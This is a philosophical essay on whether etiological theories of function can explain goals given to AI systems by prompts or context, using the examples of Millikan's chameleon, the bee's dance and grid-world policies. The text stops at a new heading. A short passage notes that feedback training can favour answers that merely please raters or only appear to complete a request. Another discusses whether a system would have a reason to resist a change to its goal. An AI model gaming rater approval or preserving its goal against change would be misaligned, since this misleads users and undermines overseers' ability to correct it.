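# Goals formed in context or without training, and how far etiological accounts can explain them

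## What is an etiological account of a goal, and which goals seem to escape it?

On an etiological account, a system's goals depend on the causal history that explains why the system exists or persists. Philosophers of biology developed the idea to explain the functions of organs and traits. On this account, a heart is for pumping blood because hearts persisted by pumping blood. Philosophers of mind borrowed the idea to explain what thoughts are about. Some now apply it to machine learning, where training gives a system a history that resembles selection in several ways. But current AI systems also pursue goals that no training run seems to have selected, such as a task a user typed a minute ago, and it is not obvious what history could determine those goals.

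### The triviality objection

Saying that a system has a goal whenever its behaviour maximises some quantity would be simpler than appealing to its history, but it would mean that everything has a goal. This is known as the triviality objection. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) uses a glacier as an example of something that interacts with its surroundings without being subject to any standard of success. As the ice slides down a valley, it leaves a ridge of rubble at the bottom. One could describe it as maximising the size of the ridge, or as minimising its own height above the sea. Even if the ice fits neither description, one can always construct another that it does fit by giving the path it took a score of 1 and every other path a score of 0. The same method works for a kettle or a landslide, because whoever writes the target has already seen the result.

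Etiological theorists reply by asking which of a thing's many effects helps explain why the thing is there. None of the targets proposed for the glacier does, because snow and cold produced the ice, not the ridge. Zebra stripes, however, deter biting flies, according to the leading theory, which the philosopher Garson uses as his example. Striped zebras in the past left more offspring for that reason, so deterring flies helps explain why zebras have stripes now. Stripes also make zebras easy to recognise in a photograph, but that effect does not explain why zebras have them. The causal history of the stripes therefore determines their target, and an observer cannot choose a different one.

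Larry Wright started the etiological approach in 1973, and Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, treated much of the next twenty years' literature as a refinement of Wright's idea. Roughly, Wright held that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. This definition counts too many effects as functions. In a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, which Butlin repeats, a hose leaks gas, and the leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it. Wright's definition makes poisoning repairmen the leak's function, though nobody would call it that.

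### Selected effects and malfunction

The usual repair is to require selection, not just persistence. A thing's selected-effects function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier instances of it, and which therefore explains why it is there. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defended this view for biology. On her fuller definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their own reproduction plus their help to relatives) and that led natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. Buller adds to the standard formula the requirement that there was selection for the trait over some alternative.

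*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a broader definition that does not mention genes. An item has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function, and if it exists because they performed it. Words, customs, learned behaviours and tools can all qualify. A new item can also have a "derived" proper function, which it inherits from the device that made it.

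Etiological theorists must also choose how far back the relevant history goes. Selection favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but nobody thinks a penguin's flippers are for flying. Some etiological theorists therefore count only recent selection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The same choice arises for a neural network trained in several rounds, because a later round may stop maintaining what an earlier one favoured.

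Philosophers value these definitions most for allowing malfunction. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, and a defective can opener may not open a can, but Millikan can still say what each is for, because the function comes from ancestors or designs and not from present abilities. According to Garson, history determines which function a trait has, while the trait's current dispositions determine whether it can perform that function. An account based only on what a thing does now has difficulty explaining malfunction. Millikan discusses Robert Cummins's theory, on which the function of a part is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system. On that theory, clouds arguably have the function of making rain within the water cycle. Millikan agrees that clouds function as rain producers but denies that they have any purpose, and a cloud that produces no rain has not failed at anything.

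Paul Sheldon Davies disputes even this supposed strength, arguing that malfunction is impossible on historical accounts. In response, Sullivan-Bissett amends the accounts with two conditions on when an item belongs to a functional kind, so that a defective item can still be a member and hence malfunction. Membership looks like a technicality for hearts, but it may matter more for software, because it is unclear whether the kind would be this network, all copies of it, or everything produced by the same training method.

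### Training as selection of weights

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Training adjusts them, and in ordinary use afterwards they stay fixed. The commonest method, gradient descent, measures the network's error on some examples (the "loss", L) and then shifts every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

w′ = w − η∇L(w)

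Here ∇L(w) is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and η sets the step size. After very many such steps, the remaining weights are ones that produced good outputs.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat training as a form of selection. Configurations of weights that reduce error tend to persist, as do traits that raise fitness, and a configuration's function is its role in reducing the loss. They acknowledge that mutations arise at random, whereas training moves the weights toward lower loss. They think this difference is harmless because in both cases an optimisation process gives a clear sense of what the goal is and what counts as pursuing it normally or abnormally.

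That defence relies on "optimisation", the notion that the triviality objection puts in doubt. A better defence compares training with evolution. In evolution, variants arise first and the environment then sorts them. Gradient descent instead calculates which small change would have lowered the error on the examples just seen, and makes that change immediately. A useful pattern's past success therefore does not explain why it first appeared, but the same is true of a useful mutation. Selection explains why the mutation spread and lasted. Similarly, later training steps leave a useful pattern of weights in place because removing it would raise the error. The pattern's effects explain why it persists, which is all the etiological account needs.

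The requirement of competitors is harder to meet. Buller's formula refers to alternatives and Millikan's to copies, but a single network in training has no offspring or siblings. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) looks for the competitors inside the network. It treats the random initial weights as an abundant stock of variation, from which gradient descent amplifies the patterns that reduce error. Garson instead drops the demand for copying. On his generalised selected effects theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused its differential reproduction or retention in a population. His reason is that neurons do not reproduce, though some outlast others because of what they do. He also counts trial and error as a source of new functions. For example, an infant who finds that a piercing cry brings its father sooner, and who comes to cry that way, has acquired a behaviour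 with a new function.

If retention is enough to give something a function, the account risks admitting trivial cases again. Soft rocks on a beach erode and hard ones remain, yet withstanding erosion is not what a rock's hardness is for. Garson includes the words "in a population" to exclude such cases. Butlin, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, instead lists learning from feedback as a separate source of functions alongside natural selection. Learning and natural selection can both build complex adaptations on top of earlier ones, and both equip systems to bring about outcomes robustly, whereas erosion does neither. Training a network is plainly a kind of learning, so the case for treating it as a source of functions is fairly strong, whatever one decides about neurons and rocks.

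### A function is not yet a goal

Even if trained weights have functions, the trained system may not have a goal. A heart has a function, which it can perform well or badly, but it does not pursue anything. Butlin starts from this distinction and asks what kind of history gives rise to goals as well as functions.

Butlin begins from Fred Dretske's theory of agency, on which a system acts when it produces an output in response to an internal state, and has learned to do so partly because that state correlates with some feature of the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition, and so does AlexNet, a 2012 network that learned to sort images into 1000 categories. In training, AlexNet receives an image, produces its guesses and gets the correct label, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights. Some internal pattern comes to correlate with images of pandas, and the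 network learns to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs. Butlin finds it implausible that AlexNet pursues any goal, so he concludes that Dretske's condition is too weak.

The contrast case is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the running score. Its actions change what appears on the screen next. Nobody gives it the correct move, only the change in score, and a move that scores nothing may be the only way to a position where high scores are possible. DQN handles this by estimating a quantity Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move it shifts the estimate in the direction of

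R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, s′ the new situation, a′ the best action there by current estimates, and γ a discount on later rewards. If the move led somewhere better than the old estimate implied, the estimate goes up. Credit for a reward thereby passes back, step by step, to the earlier moves that made it possible.

Out of this contrast comes Butlin's instrumental view. An entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

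1. At least some of its outputs depend on which input it has received, and it came to respond in this selective way through a process that involves learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about how outputs lead from one input to the next influences the process, and that the process functions to promote a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

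AlexNet meets the condition on learning but not the one on instrumental value, because its answers have no effect on which image comes next, and its training method could not exploit such an effect if there were one. DQN meets both conditions. Butlin intends this account of agency to be equivalent to an account of goals, on which a system has a goal when one can explain its outputs by the contribution that outputs of that kind made to reward over an episode. The goal belongs to the whole system, because the whole system interacts with the environment, while functions belong to its parts.

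On Butlin's etiological account, a system must have the right kind of history to be an agent. One could record the policy of a successful game player (its rule for choosing actions in each situation) and train a second network to copy it move by move, in the way that AlexNet learned its labels. The copy would play just as well, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its own training never took account of what its moves led to. The instrumental value of the moves explains only why the training data look as they do. Engineers can also freeze a reward-trained system so that it learns nothing more. On Butlin's view it remains an agent, because the same history still explains what it does. Both verdicts follow from making history the test, and neither would appeal to someone who thought that goals were a matter of present behaviour.

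Butlin's goals are standards of success that apply to a whole system because of how it came about. He says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way rather than out of habit. Someone who finds a goal in one of the cases below where Butlin would find none may therefore be using the word in another sense, and part of the work is to tell when that is so.

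### Four ways to reach a blue square

Four hypothetical systems start from the same corner of a grid of coloured squares. Each takes a short route to the only blue square and stops there. An onlooker who saw only these runs could not tell the systems apart.

1. The *rewarded policy* is a network that received a reward in training whenever it reached a blue square. The designers moved the blue square about between episodes, so that only its colour went with the reward.
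2. The *instructed policy* is a network that received a reward for going to whatever colour its input named. Its input now contains the word "blue". Engineers call this a goal-conditioned policy, a rule for choosing actions that takes the goal as one of its inputs.
3. The *in-context learner* is a model with fixed weights. It has before it a record of earlier episodes in which entering a red or green square paid nothing and entering a blue one paid 1. Nobody has told it to go to blue.
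4. The *planner* is a search program that a person wrote by hand. It has a map of the grid, tries out sequences of moves on the map, and returns the shortest one that ends in a square for which the test "is this square blue?" comes out true. No part of it has undergone training.

The instructed policy and the in-context learner both depend on the context, which is the text or other input a model has when it acts, including instructions, examples and the model's own earlier output. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish a network's weights, which are comparatively permanent, from its activations, the temporary states that arise as it processes a particular input. Changing the context changes the activations but not the weights. In-context learning occurs when examples or feedback in the context change a model's behaviour in this way.

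The etiological account fits the rewarded policy directly. Suppose the policy learned by DQN's method in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with the blue square at the end. The discount γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero and, for simplicity, each update replaces the old estimate completely. The first time the policy steps from C onto blue, the error is 1 + 0 − 0, and the estimate for that step rises to 1. On the next run, the step from B to C earns no reward, but the step that follows it has an estimate of 1, so the estimate for the step from B to C rises to 0.9. On the run after that, the estimate for the step from A to B rises to 0.81. The policy steps from A to B because steps of that sort led to blue in the past, so both of Butlin's conditions hold.

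The account also allows for failure. If a change in the lighting sends the rewarded policy to a purple square, the policy has failed by a standard set by its own history, not by an observer. It is less clear whether the goal is to reach blue squares or to get reward. Butlin's wording favours reward, but the policy got reward by reaching blue squares, and on this grid the same outcomes count as successes under either description.

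The other three systems on the grid are a problem for etiological accounts. In 1989 Millikan claimed that, as a matter of fact, every complicated goal-directed item has a corresponding proper function. She was willing to deny purposes to a person's accidental duplicate, but thought such a duplicate too improbable to count against a theory about the actual world. These three systems are not improbable. Programmers have written planners for decades, and people now ordinarily direct language models with instructions and examples in context.

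The instructed policy goes to a blue square when its input contains "blue" and to a red square when its input contains "red", and most people would say that it has a different goal in each case. But the weights and the training that produced them are the same in both cases, so that history cannot by itself explain the difference. Training favoured the general effect of reaching the named colour. If some training episodes named blue, one could at least cite past arrivals at blue squares that helped to keep the weights in place. If the designers held blue back, so that the system receives the word as an instruction for the first time today, there are no such arrivals to cite.

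The user supplied the word "blue", but that doesn't explain why the word should give this system a goal when typing it into a pocket calculator would not. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) leaves this open when it calls AI in general "allotelic", meaning that users supply its goals from outside.

The in-context learner raises the same problem, since the same weights would have pursued red if the record had shown red being rewarded. This learner has a series of good and bad outcomes instead of an instruction, and outcomes look more like the raw material of selection than a typed word does. But the outcomes haven't changed the weights. If anything has been selected, it would have to be something in the activations, which last only while the model processes the context.

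The planner has no training history. Butlin denies that planning alone makes a system an agent, because it does not involve learning, although he concedes that the learning requirement needs more defence than he gives it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) suggests several possible sources for the purposes of AI systems in general: the role that designers had in mind, whatever promotes the system's own equivalent of survival, or the aims of humans and machine taken together. It does not choose among them. For a short search program, the designer is the natural candidate, as with a can opener. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that many etiological theorists would hesitate to accept this, because functions cannot depend on what somebody intended if they are to explain how minds come to be about anything. This circularity may not matter to a reader who only wants to know what the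 program is for. But if the program's purpose comes from its designer, "reach blue" might be the programmer's goal and not the program's.

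## How can past selection give a purpose to something new?

If designers hold the word "blue" back from training, no past arrivals at blue squares can explain why the instructed policy should head for one now. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about a similar difficulty with human thoughts, called the problem of novel contents. Teleosemantics is the theory that what a thought is about depends on functions, including those of the mechanisms that make and use it. If the functions come from natural selection, the theory can easily explain how a frog could represent flies, because frogs that responded to flies in the right way ate better. Explaining how anyone could think about democracy is harder, because nobody's ancestors left more offspring by responding to democracies, or to Garson's examples of microwave ovens and celebrities.

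Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, traces the problem to a more general doubt. Selection works over generations, but an organism acquires many traits within its own lifetime, including learned habits, strengthened connections between neurons, and bodily features that develop only in certain environments. These particular items have no ancestors that selection could have favoured, so it can seem that a selected-effects theory must deny them functions.

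Millikan's answer dates from her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. In *Biofunctions* (2002), she complained that almost all writers on the subject had overlooked or misunderstood it, and claimed that the kinds of function it introduces include explicit human purposes.

### The chameleon

Millikan's standard example is a chameleon that changes colour to match its surroundings. Roloff notes that biologists have suggested the colour changes may also, or instead, be signals to other chameleons, but the example assumes they are camouflage. Selection favoured the mechanisms that rearrange pigment in the chameleon's skin because they made the skin match whatever the animal was sitting on, not because they made it green or brown. Millikan calls this a relational proper function, a function to produce something that stands in a certain relation to something already there.

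Suppose the chameleon climbs onto a mossy wall with a pattern of greens that no chameleon has met before. Let m(b) be the skin pattern that matches a background b. The mechanism's relational function is to produce m(b) for whatever b is present. The wall is the adaptor, the item that fills the open place in the relational function on this occasion, and it gives the mechanism the adapted proper function of producing m(wall). No ancestor produced m(wall), but ancestors survived because they produced m(b) for many other backgrounds.

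When the mechanism works, a green pattern appears on the chameleon's skin. Millikan calls such a product an adapted device. The pattern has a derived proper function, hiding the chameleon from predators, because the mechanism that made it hid earlier chameleons by making patterns that matched their surroundings. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, point out that the pattern has this function even if no chameleon has displayed it before. It has no direct function from a selection history of its own, because it is not a copy of any earlier pattern.

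### The bee's dance

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a "waggle dance". The dance varies with where the nectar is relative to the hive and the sun, and other bees fly in the corresponding direction. Suppose today's nectar lies to the southeast. Roloff sorts the functions involved as follows.

| The dance-making mechanism's function in general | The mechanism's adapted function today | The single dance's derived function |
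|---|---|---|
| Produce a dance that corresponds to the location of the nectar | Produce this particular dance | None |
| Make other bees fly towards that nectar | Make them fly southeast | Make them fly southeast |
| Bring in nectar | None, since this function is not relational | Bring in nectar |

Selection favoured the mechanism only for the general functions in the left-hand column. A particular dance may be new in the history of the species, and so may its function of making bees fly southeast over exactly this distance. Bringing in nectar is an old function that every dance inherits in the same form. The dance inherits nothing from the top row, which covers the mechanism's production of the dance, because a dance does not have the function of producing itself.

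### What a new item can inherit

Roloff turns this into a definition. Let m be the producer and m* the new item. Let F1 be the producer's function of making items like m*, and let F2 be some further effect. Then m* has F2 as a derived proper function if and only if:

1. m has both F1 and F2 as proper functions;
2. m performs F2 by first performing F1;
3. m produced m* in accordance with an explanation that approximates, to some undefined degree, a Normal explanation of how m performs F1.

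For the chameleon, F1 is making a skin pattern that matches the background and F2 is hiding the animal.

Millikan says that derived functions "lie beyond" the making of the item. The restriction matters because most biological parts do several things. A duck's feathers keep it warm and trap the air that keeps it afloat, but they do not do either by means of the other. If the chameleon's pigment mechanism also had the function of sealing small wounds, then without the restriction the green pattern would inherit that function too, and would count as a failure whenever a cut stayed open. The restriction limits the pattern's inherited functions to what the mechanism does by means of patterns.

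The new item does not need to have undergone selection itself. Under the generalised selected effects theory, by contrast, an item gets a function of its own only if it has outlasted others in a population. A skin pattern that lasts only a minute and has no rivals would not meet that condition.

### Normal explanations and faulty products

Millikan uses "Normal explanation", with a capital N, for an explanation of how things of a certain kind typically performed their function on the past occasions when they succeeded, and so helped to bring about their own selection. This may differ from what usually happens. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, repeats Millikan's example of sperm, which are there to fertilise eggs although most never do. The Normal explanation describes how the few that succeeded did so.

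The shortest such explanation shows how the result follows from the item's structure, the conditions around it and the relevant laws of nature. A fuller one also explains where those conditions usually came from. For the chameleon, a short explanation might start with the signals that reach the pigment cells, and a fuller one would add that the colour of the background caused those signals.

If a new item had to come about exactly as a Normal explanation describes, only flawless products would have derived functions. Roloff shows that this strict condition would rule out false beliefs. On Millikan's theory, a belief is an adapted device, and the mechanisms that form beliefs have the relational function of making them correspond to the world, so every belief formed in the fully Normal way would be true. Someone who sees a coat on a hook in the dark and thinks there is a man in the hall would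 have only something resembling a belief. The looser condition counts this thought as a false belief because the person formed it by nearly the usual process, but in bad light.

Malformed organs need similar leniency. A deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing, and Millikan says the same of a mispronounced word that nobody understands. Both belong to families of items with functions, even though neither is a good copy. An item can also fall short when nothing is wrong with the mechanism behind it. Roloff compares a broken coffee machine with a working one that has no coffee in it. Neither makes coffee, but only the broken one malfunctions. (Roloff applies the same leniency to habits that drugs reinforce.)

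This leniency makes the theory vague, because neither Millikan nor Roloff says how far production may depart from the Normal explanation before the product has no function. A thought that follows a misleading glimpse clearly has one, but it is unclear whether a thought that follows a blow to the head does. Vague boundaries are common in biology and do not refute the theory. But the looser the condition, the easier it is to claim that any odd output of a selected mechanism has a purpose and has failed at it, which revives a mild form of the triviality objection.

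### From nectar to democracy

Roloff applies the same steps to concepts. Humans plausibly have mechanisms whose relational function is to form a concept of whatever they have just experienced. When someone first hears about democracy, democracy is the adaptor, and the mechanisms acquire the adapted function of producing a concept of it. The concept inherits the function of collecting and storing information about democracies. Earlier humans lacked this concept, but they formed others with the same mechanisms and benefited from them.

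Intentions work in a similar way. Millikan holds that an explicit intention's proper function matches its content, so an intention to buy a microwave oven has the function of bringing about the purchase. Ryder and colleagues give a simpler case from the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. Its states have the function of producing limb positions, and a rule maps different states to different positions. A state can therefore have the function of producing a specific posture that no ancestor ever adopted, which comes close to what an etiological account of new goals would need.

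But an opponent could challenge the choice of relation. The chameleon's ancestors sat on a finite number of backgrounds, and their success fits the functions "match whatever is there" and "match any background that chameleons have sat on before" equally well. On the narrower description, the mossy wall is not an adaptor, so the new pattern gets no purpose from past selection.

Millikan replies, in a passage quoted by Martínez (2010) in *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, that one must describe functions and their performance "in the most general way possible". This is presumably because a list of past colours would add nothing to the explanation. The chameleons survived because their skin matched the background, and the same process produced every match. Ryder and colleagues describe a related way of choosing among the conditions that success depends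 on. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, the other beavers flee. They need oxygen to flee, but the slap represents danger and not oxygen, because the time and place of the slaps vary with those of danger.

This reply works well when a mechanism handles every case by one process. It is weaker when the mechanism handled different ranges of cases in different ways, because a new case might fall outside all of those ranges, and no single explanation of past success would extend to it.

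### Is the answer ad hoc?

Garson grants that Millikan's theory of direct and derived functions can assign functions to the products of learning and of selection among neurons, but he thinks it lacks elegance. In his view, Millikan first denies direct functions to anything that does not reproduce, then uses a second distinction to bring the excluded items back, when the core theory should have covered them on its own. He also thinks the method is "still quite limited", because a bee can vary the time, place, angle and speed of its dance, but no change in these would make the dance about communism.

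Roloff replies that this limit is specific to the bees. The relational function of the dance-making mechanism is narrow because only the location of nectar can fill its open place, whereas a concept-forming mechanism could accept almost anything there. This is a good reply to the charge that derived functions are inherently limited, but psychologists would still have to find out whether humans have such an open-ended mechanism. Garson is not well placed to deny that they do, because he and David Papineau accept that classical conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate one event with another, evolved to represent whatever regularities the animal's surroundings display. That function is about as open-ended as the one Roloff needs.

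To the complaint about elegance, Roloff replies that adapted functions add no second theory. To say that the mechanism is for producing green today is only to restate its relational function and mention the background. Martínez, who is more critical of Millikan, reaches the same view of adapted functions by way of a point about logic. Write F[…] for "has the function of making it the case that …". The relational function then has the form

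F[if a, then f(a)]

and it does not in general follow that

if a, then F[f(a)].

His example is a key-copying machine, which has the function of producing a key of shape S if someone puts in a key of shape S. It does not follow that producing shape S is one of the machine's functions, since nobody designed the machine with S in mind. Martínez concludes that talk of an adapted function can only be shorthand for saying that the mechanism has the relational function and that a is present. Millikan herself calls an adapted function an "iffy" function whose "if" part has been asserted.

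Garson would also need this kind of shorthand, so it is not ad hoc. On his theory, some mechanisms persist because they produce matches, so their functions will also be relational.

### One kind of function or two?

The function of the product is harder to treat as mere shorthand. Capraru objects that Millikan uses one name for two kinds of function. Direct functions come from a history of selection, while derived functions come from the recent activity of something that already has a function. He argues that someone could accept that a chameleon's brain structures are for camouflage, and that they have normally achieved it by producing patterns that matched the background, and still deny that the present pattern has any function. The denial is strange, but Capraru sees no contradiction in it, as there would be if derived functions followed logically from direct ones.

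Capraru rejects one possible defence of Millikan, which assigns the function to the match between skin and background on the grounds that such matches have recurred and have saved chameleons in the past. He objects that a stranger may use a pen decades after it was made, on another continent, so the pen does not match anything in particular when it leaves the factory. Roloff replies that a theory can allow both relational functions, like those of cameras and blood pressure gauges, and non-relational ones, like those of pens and hammers. Roloff thinks the unity worth having is that every function depends on a selection history, which for a derived function is the producer's.

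This does not fully answer Capraru's test. Suppose "the pattern is for hiding the chameleon" means only that the mechanism behind the pattern has the function of hiding chameleons by making such patterns. Then the denial is contradictory, and there is only one kind of function. But the pattern's function is then just a fact about the mechanism. If the pattern is also subject to a standard of its own, something more has to explain the source of that standard.

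Martínez presses this point with the example of a faulty bee dance. A bee finds nectar in the direction of the sun, but its dance sends the other bees the opposite way. The mechanism that produced the dance has failed. On Roloff's definition, the dance has failed too, provided the mechanism made it in roughly the Normal way, because the dance inherited the function of sending bees towards the sun. Martínez thinks this is a mistake. The dance is new, so no past success of its own explains why it exists, and only a different dance could have sent the bees the right way.

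The remark about being a different dance is not very persuasive. If a council orders a road sign that points right and the painter makes it point left, the sign fails at its purpose, even though it could have succeeded only with a different arrow. But the council's intention is an obvious source of the sign's purpose, and Martínez is right to ask what the source would be for the dance.

Millikan later answered that all bee dances belong to one family, whose general function is to send bees in whatever direction corresponds to the form of the dance. This gives the single dance a direct function, but the faulty dance now performs this function perfectly, because the bees fly where its form directs them, and fails only to bring in nectar. Martínez also observes that this answer makes derived functions unnecessary in the example. He prefers to keep all the standards with the producer and explain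 the meaning of short-lived states without giving them functions of their own.

Capraru instead proposes a theory with a single clause. A thing has the function of causing an effect when the causal explanation of its origin makes it the norm both that the thing causes the effect and that the effect contributes to the "homestates" of whatever produced the thing. A homestate is a condition that a system tends to reach from many starting points because it adjusts to disturbances, as a homing pigeon returns home from many places. One advantage of the theory is that it allows a bridge to have different functions for the authorities who commissioned it, the architects, and the politicians who hope to win votes with it.

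But Capraru needs a step much like Millikan's to explain new purposes. He argues that people's ancestors normally survived by fulfilling their intentions, so it is normal for a person's intentions today to be fulfilled, whatever they are. This moves from ancestors' success with intentions in general to a standard for a particular intention that nobody has had before. It is no easier to justify than Millikan's step from matching backgrounds in general to a standard for one new skin pattern.

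### Whose purpose is it?

Even if the notion of derived functions is sound, these functions may not be the purposes of an agent. In 2004 Millikan claimed that "no interesting theoretical line can be drawn" between biological and intentional purposes. Smith (2020), in *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, draws one using biology's distinction between ultimate explanations of why a trait evolved and proximate explanations of how it works in the living animal. Smith argues that people's intentions are proximately purposeful, while the neural mechanisms behind them are ultimately purposeful. She finds it plausible that both have proper functions, but she denies that intentions are purposeful only for that reason, and she holds that derived functions do not remove the difference.

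An etiological theorist can answer the cruder objection that everyone's real purpose would have to be reproduction, because the intention to buy a microwave oven has a specific function that concerns microwave ovens. But new items also inherit the more distant functions of their producers. The mechanisms that form intentions presumably evolved because acting on intentions helped people to survive and reproduce. If someone decides never to have children, the decision would then have the function of keeping this person childless and, further along the chain, of contributing to reproduction. Millikan accepts that a device can have many functions, and Roloff counts it as a merit that the theory can account for conflicts between them, but only one of these two functions is the person's purpose.

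The bee's dance suggests how to tell which function is the agent's purpose. The dance inherits the function of sending bees southeast, which varies with the form of the dance, and the function of bringing in nectar, which every dance has. Similarly, a decision not to have children has the function of keeping the person childless, which varies with what the person decides, and the function of contributing to reproduction, which every decision has. An etiological theorist can therefore identify the agent's purpose with the function that varies, which also matches the content of the intention. With this addition, the theory gives the right purpose in ordinary cases.

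Millikan's account of derived functions does not settle whether the mechanism's history makes the purpose belong to the agent. González de Prado Salas argues in *Whose purposes?* that the purposes evolution introduces belong to lineages, not to individual traits or organisms, and so cannot provide a satisfactory account of thought and intentional action. Etiological theorists can reply that a derived function does belong to an individual item, such as this afternoon's dance, even though it depends on what happened to other bees long ago. But that item is a dance, a skin pattern or an intention, whereas Butlin's goals belong to the whole system. Even if a state has the function of reaching blue, it takes a further argument to show that the system has the goal of reaching blue, and Millikan's definitions do not contain one.

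### Where there is nothing to inherit

Roloff concedes that the theory cannot give a function to every new trait. Suppose a mutation causes a lizard's skin to match its background for the first time in its lineage. The matching skin may save the lizard's life, but hiding the lizard is not yet its function, because no earlier skin of that kind had been selected for anything and no mechanism with a relational function produced it. The particular patterns on the skin have no derived functions either, because the mechanism that makes them has no function to pass on.

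According to Roloff, Garson's generalised theory has the same limit, because both theories require a prior process of selection. Millikan's accidental duplicate of a person is the extreme case. Even the duplicate's scratching has no function, because selection never favoured anything that produced it.

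## Does instruction training give a prompted goal its purpose?

The instructed policy resembles the chameleon. Training rewarded the policy for going to whatever colour its input named, much as selection favoured skin that matched whatever the animal was sitting on. If the comparison holds, the policy already had the function of reaching the named colour, and the word "blue" specifies which colour that is. Past arrivals at red and green squares would then help to explain why the policy's purpose is now to reach a blue one.

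### What the training objective selects

At the start of each training episode, the designers' program draws a goal g with probability p(g) and shows it to the policy. The reward r_g depends on which goal came up. Training adjusts the weights θ to increase

J(θ) = Σ_g p(g) · E[r_g(s₀, a₀) + γ r_g(s₁, a₁) + γ² r_g(s₂, a₂) + …]

The situations the policy encounters are s₀, s₁, …, its actions are a₀, a₁, …, and γ discounts later rewards. E is the average over the runs the policy produces when its input specifies g. J is the expected total discounted reward (the expected return), averaged over goals.

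Suppose the input names one of eight equally likely colours, and the policy earns 1 for stopping on the named colour and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the discount, a policy that always stops on blue has J = 1/8, because its input names blue in one episode out of eight. A policy that always stops on the named colour has J = 1. If a change to the weights made the policy slightly more likely to reach blue when asked, but less likely, by the same amount, to reach each of the other seven when asked for them, J would fall and training would tend to undo the change. Training therefore preserves whatever turns the name of a colour into a route to that colour.

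In Millikan's terms, the trained network has the relational proper function of reaching the named colour. The word "blue" is the adaptor, and reaching blue is the network's adapted proper function on this run. The activations that the word produces are new, but on Roloff's definition they inherit the function of bringing the network to blue, because the network reaches named colours by first producing activations suited to each one. Typing "blue" into a pocket calculator creates no such function, because nobody designed or trained calculators to match their behaviour to colour words.

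A bee's dance can have the function of sending other bees southeast without the bee having that goal. The policy also avoids this difficulty. Its reward depended on where whole runs ended, so training selected the policy as a whole for the relation, and the policy meets both of Butlin's conditions for agency. Its function of earning reward is the same under every prompt, like the dance's function of bringing in nectar. The function of reaching blue depends on the prompt, so it is the better candidate for the policy's purpose on this run.

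Martínez's point about logic still applies. The policy has the function of reaching blue if its input names blue, but it doesn't follow that it has the function of reaching blue. The difference could matter in practice if the grid had a switch that changed the word in the input from "blue" to "red". A system whose goal was to reach blue would have a reason to avoid the switch. The instructed policy would have no such reason, unless the designers had included switches in the training episodes and kept rewarding it for reaching the colour it was first given. A prompted goal may therefore be a real goal, even though the system has less reason to preserve it than the rewarded policy has to preserve its own.

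### From colour words to requests

Language models get their instructions in ordinary sentences. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that developers first train a network on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This "pretraining" produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but can't reliably follow instructions. In instruction tuning, developers then train it further on selected prompts paired with good responses.

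Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise its scores from the reward model. In simplified form, training raises the average of R(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x, over many prompts. This objective has the same form as the one for the grid, with prompts in place of colours. A recipe that scores well as an answer to one request scores badly for most others, so training favours a relation between request and response.

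But a goal such as "reach blue" concerns squares, and a system that handles only text might have functions that concern only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that feedback training gives a model functions that concern the world beyond text. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by predicting tokens. Developers usually tell the people who rank responses to favour truthful ones. Whether a response earns reward then depends partly on facts about the world, so the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and a false statement counts as a failure. The model's only contact with most of these things is through what people have written, but most people can think about enriched uranium with no more contact than that.

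This argument needs qualifying because raters can reward only what they believe to be true. "Say what is true" and "say what the raters will accept" fit the training history equally well when raters are reliably right, but training favours the second when they are reliably wrong. The same problem arises with requests, since a response that only appears to do what the user asked may score as well as one that does it. The case for a function concerning the world is strongest where the reward depends on a check that is hard to fool, such as the grid program's test of a square's colour, which is about as direct as a check could be.

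Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, has a different objection. GPT-3 performed impressively before any fine-tuning (further training on particular tasks), so he thinks it would be odd if such a relatively marginal procedure determined whether a model has meaningful states. He also imagines a model trained on an artificial language whose words refer to nothing. It would presumably predict that language well, so predicting well doesn't show that a model has any function concerning the world.

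In a later note on the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do. Grindrod's objection also has less force against prompted goals than against meaning. Pretraining may explain most of a model's fluency, but later training explains much more about why the model answers a request instead of continuing it in some other plausible way, such as by listing similar requests. An etiological account depends on what explains a disposition, and a short process can explain one as well as a long process can.

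### Is a trained language model an agent?

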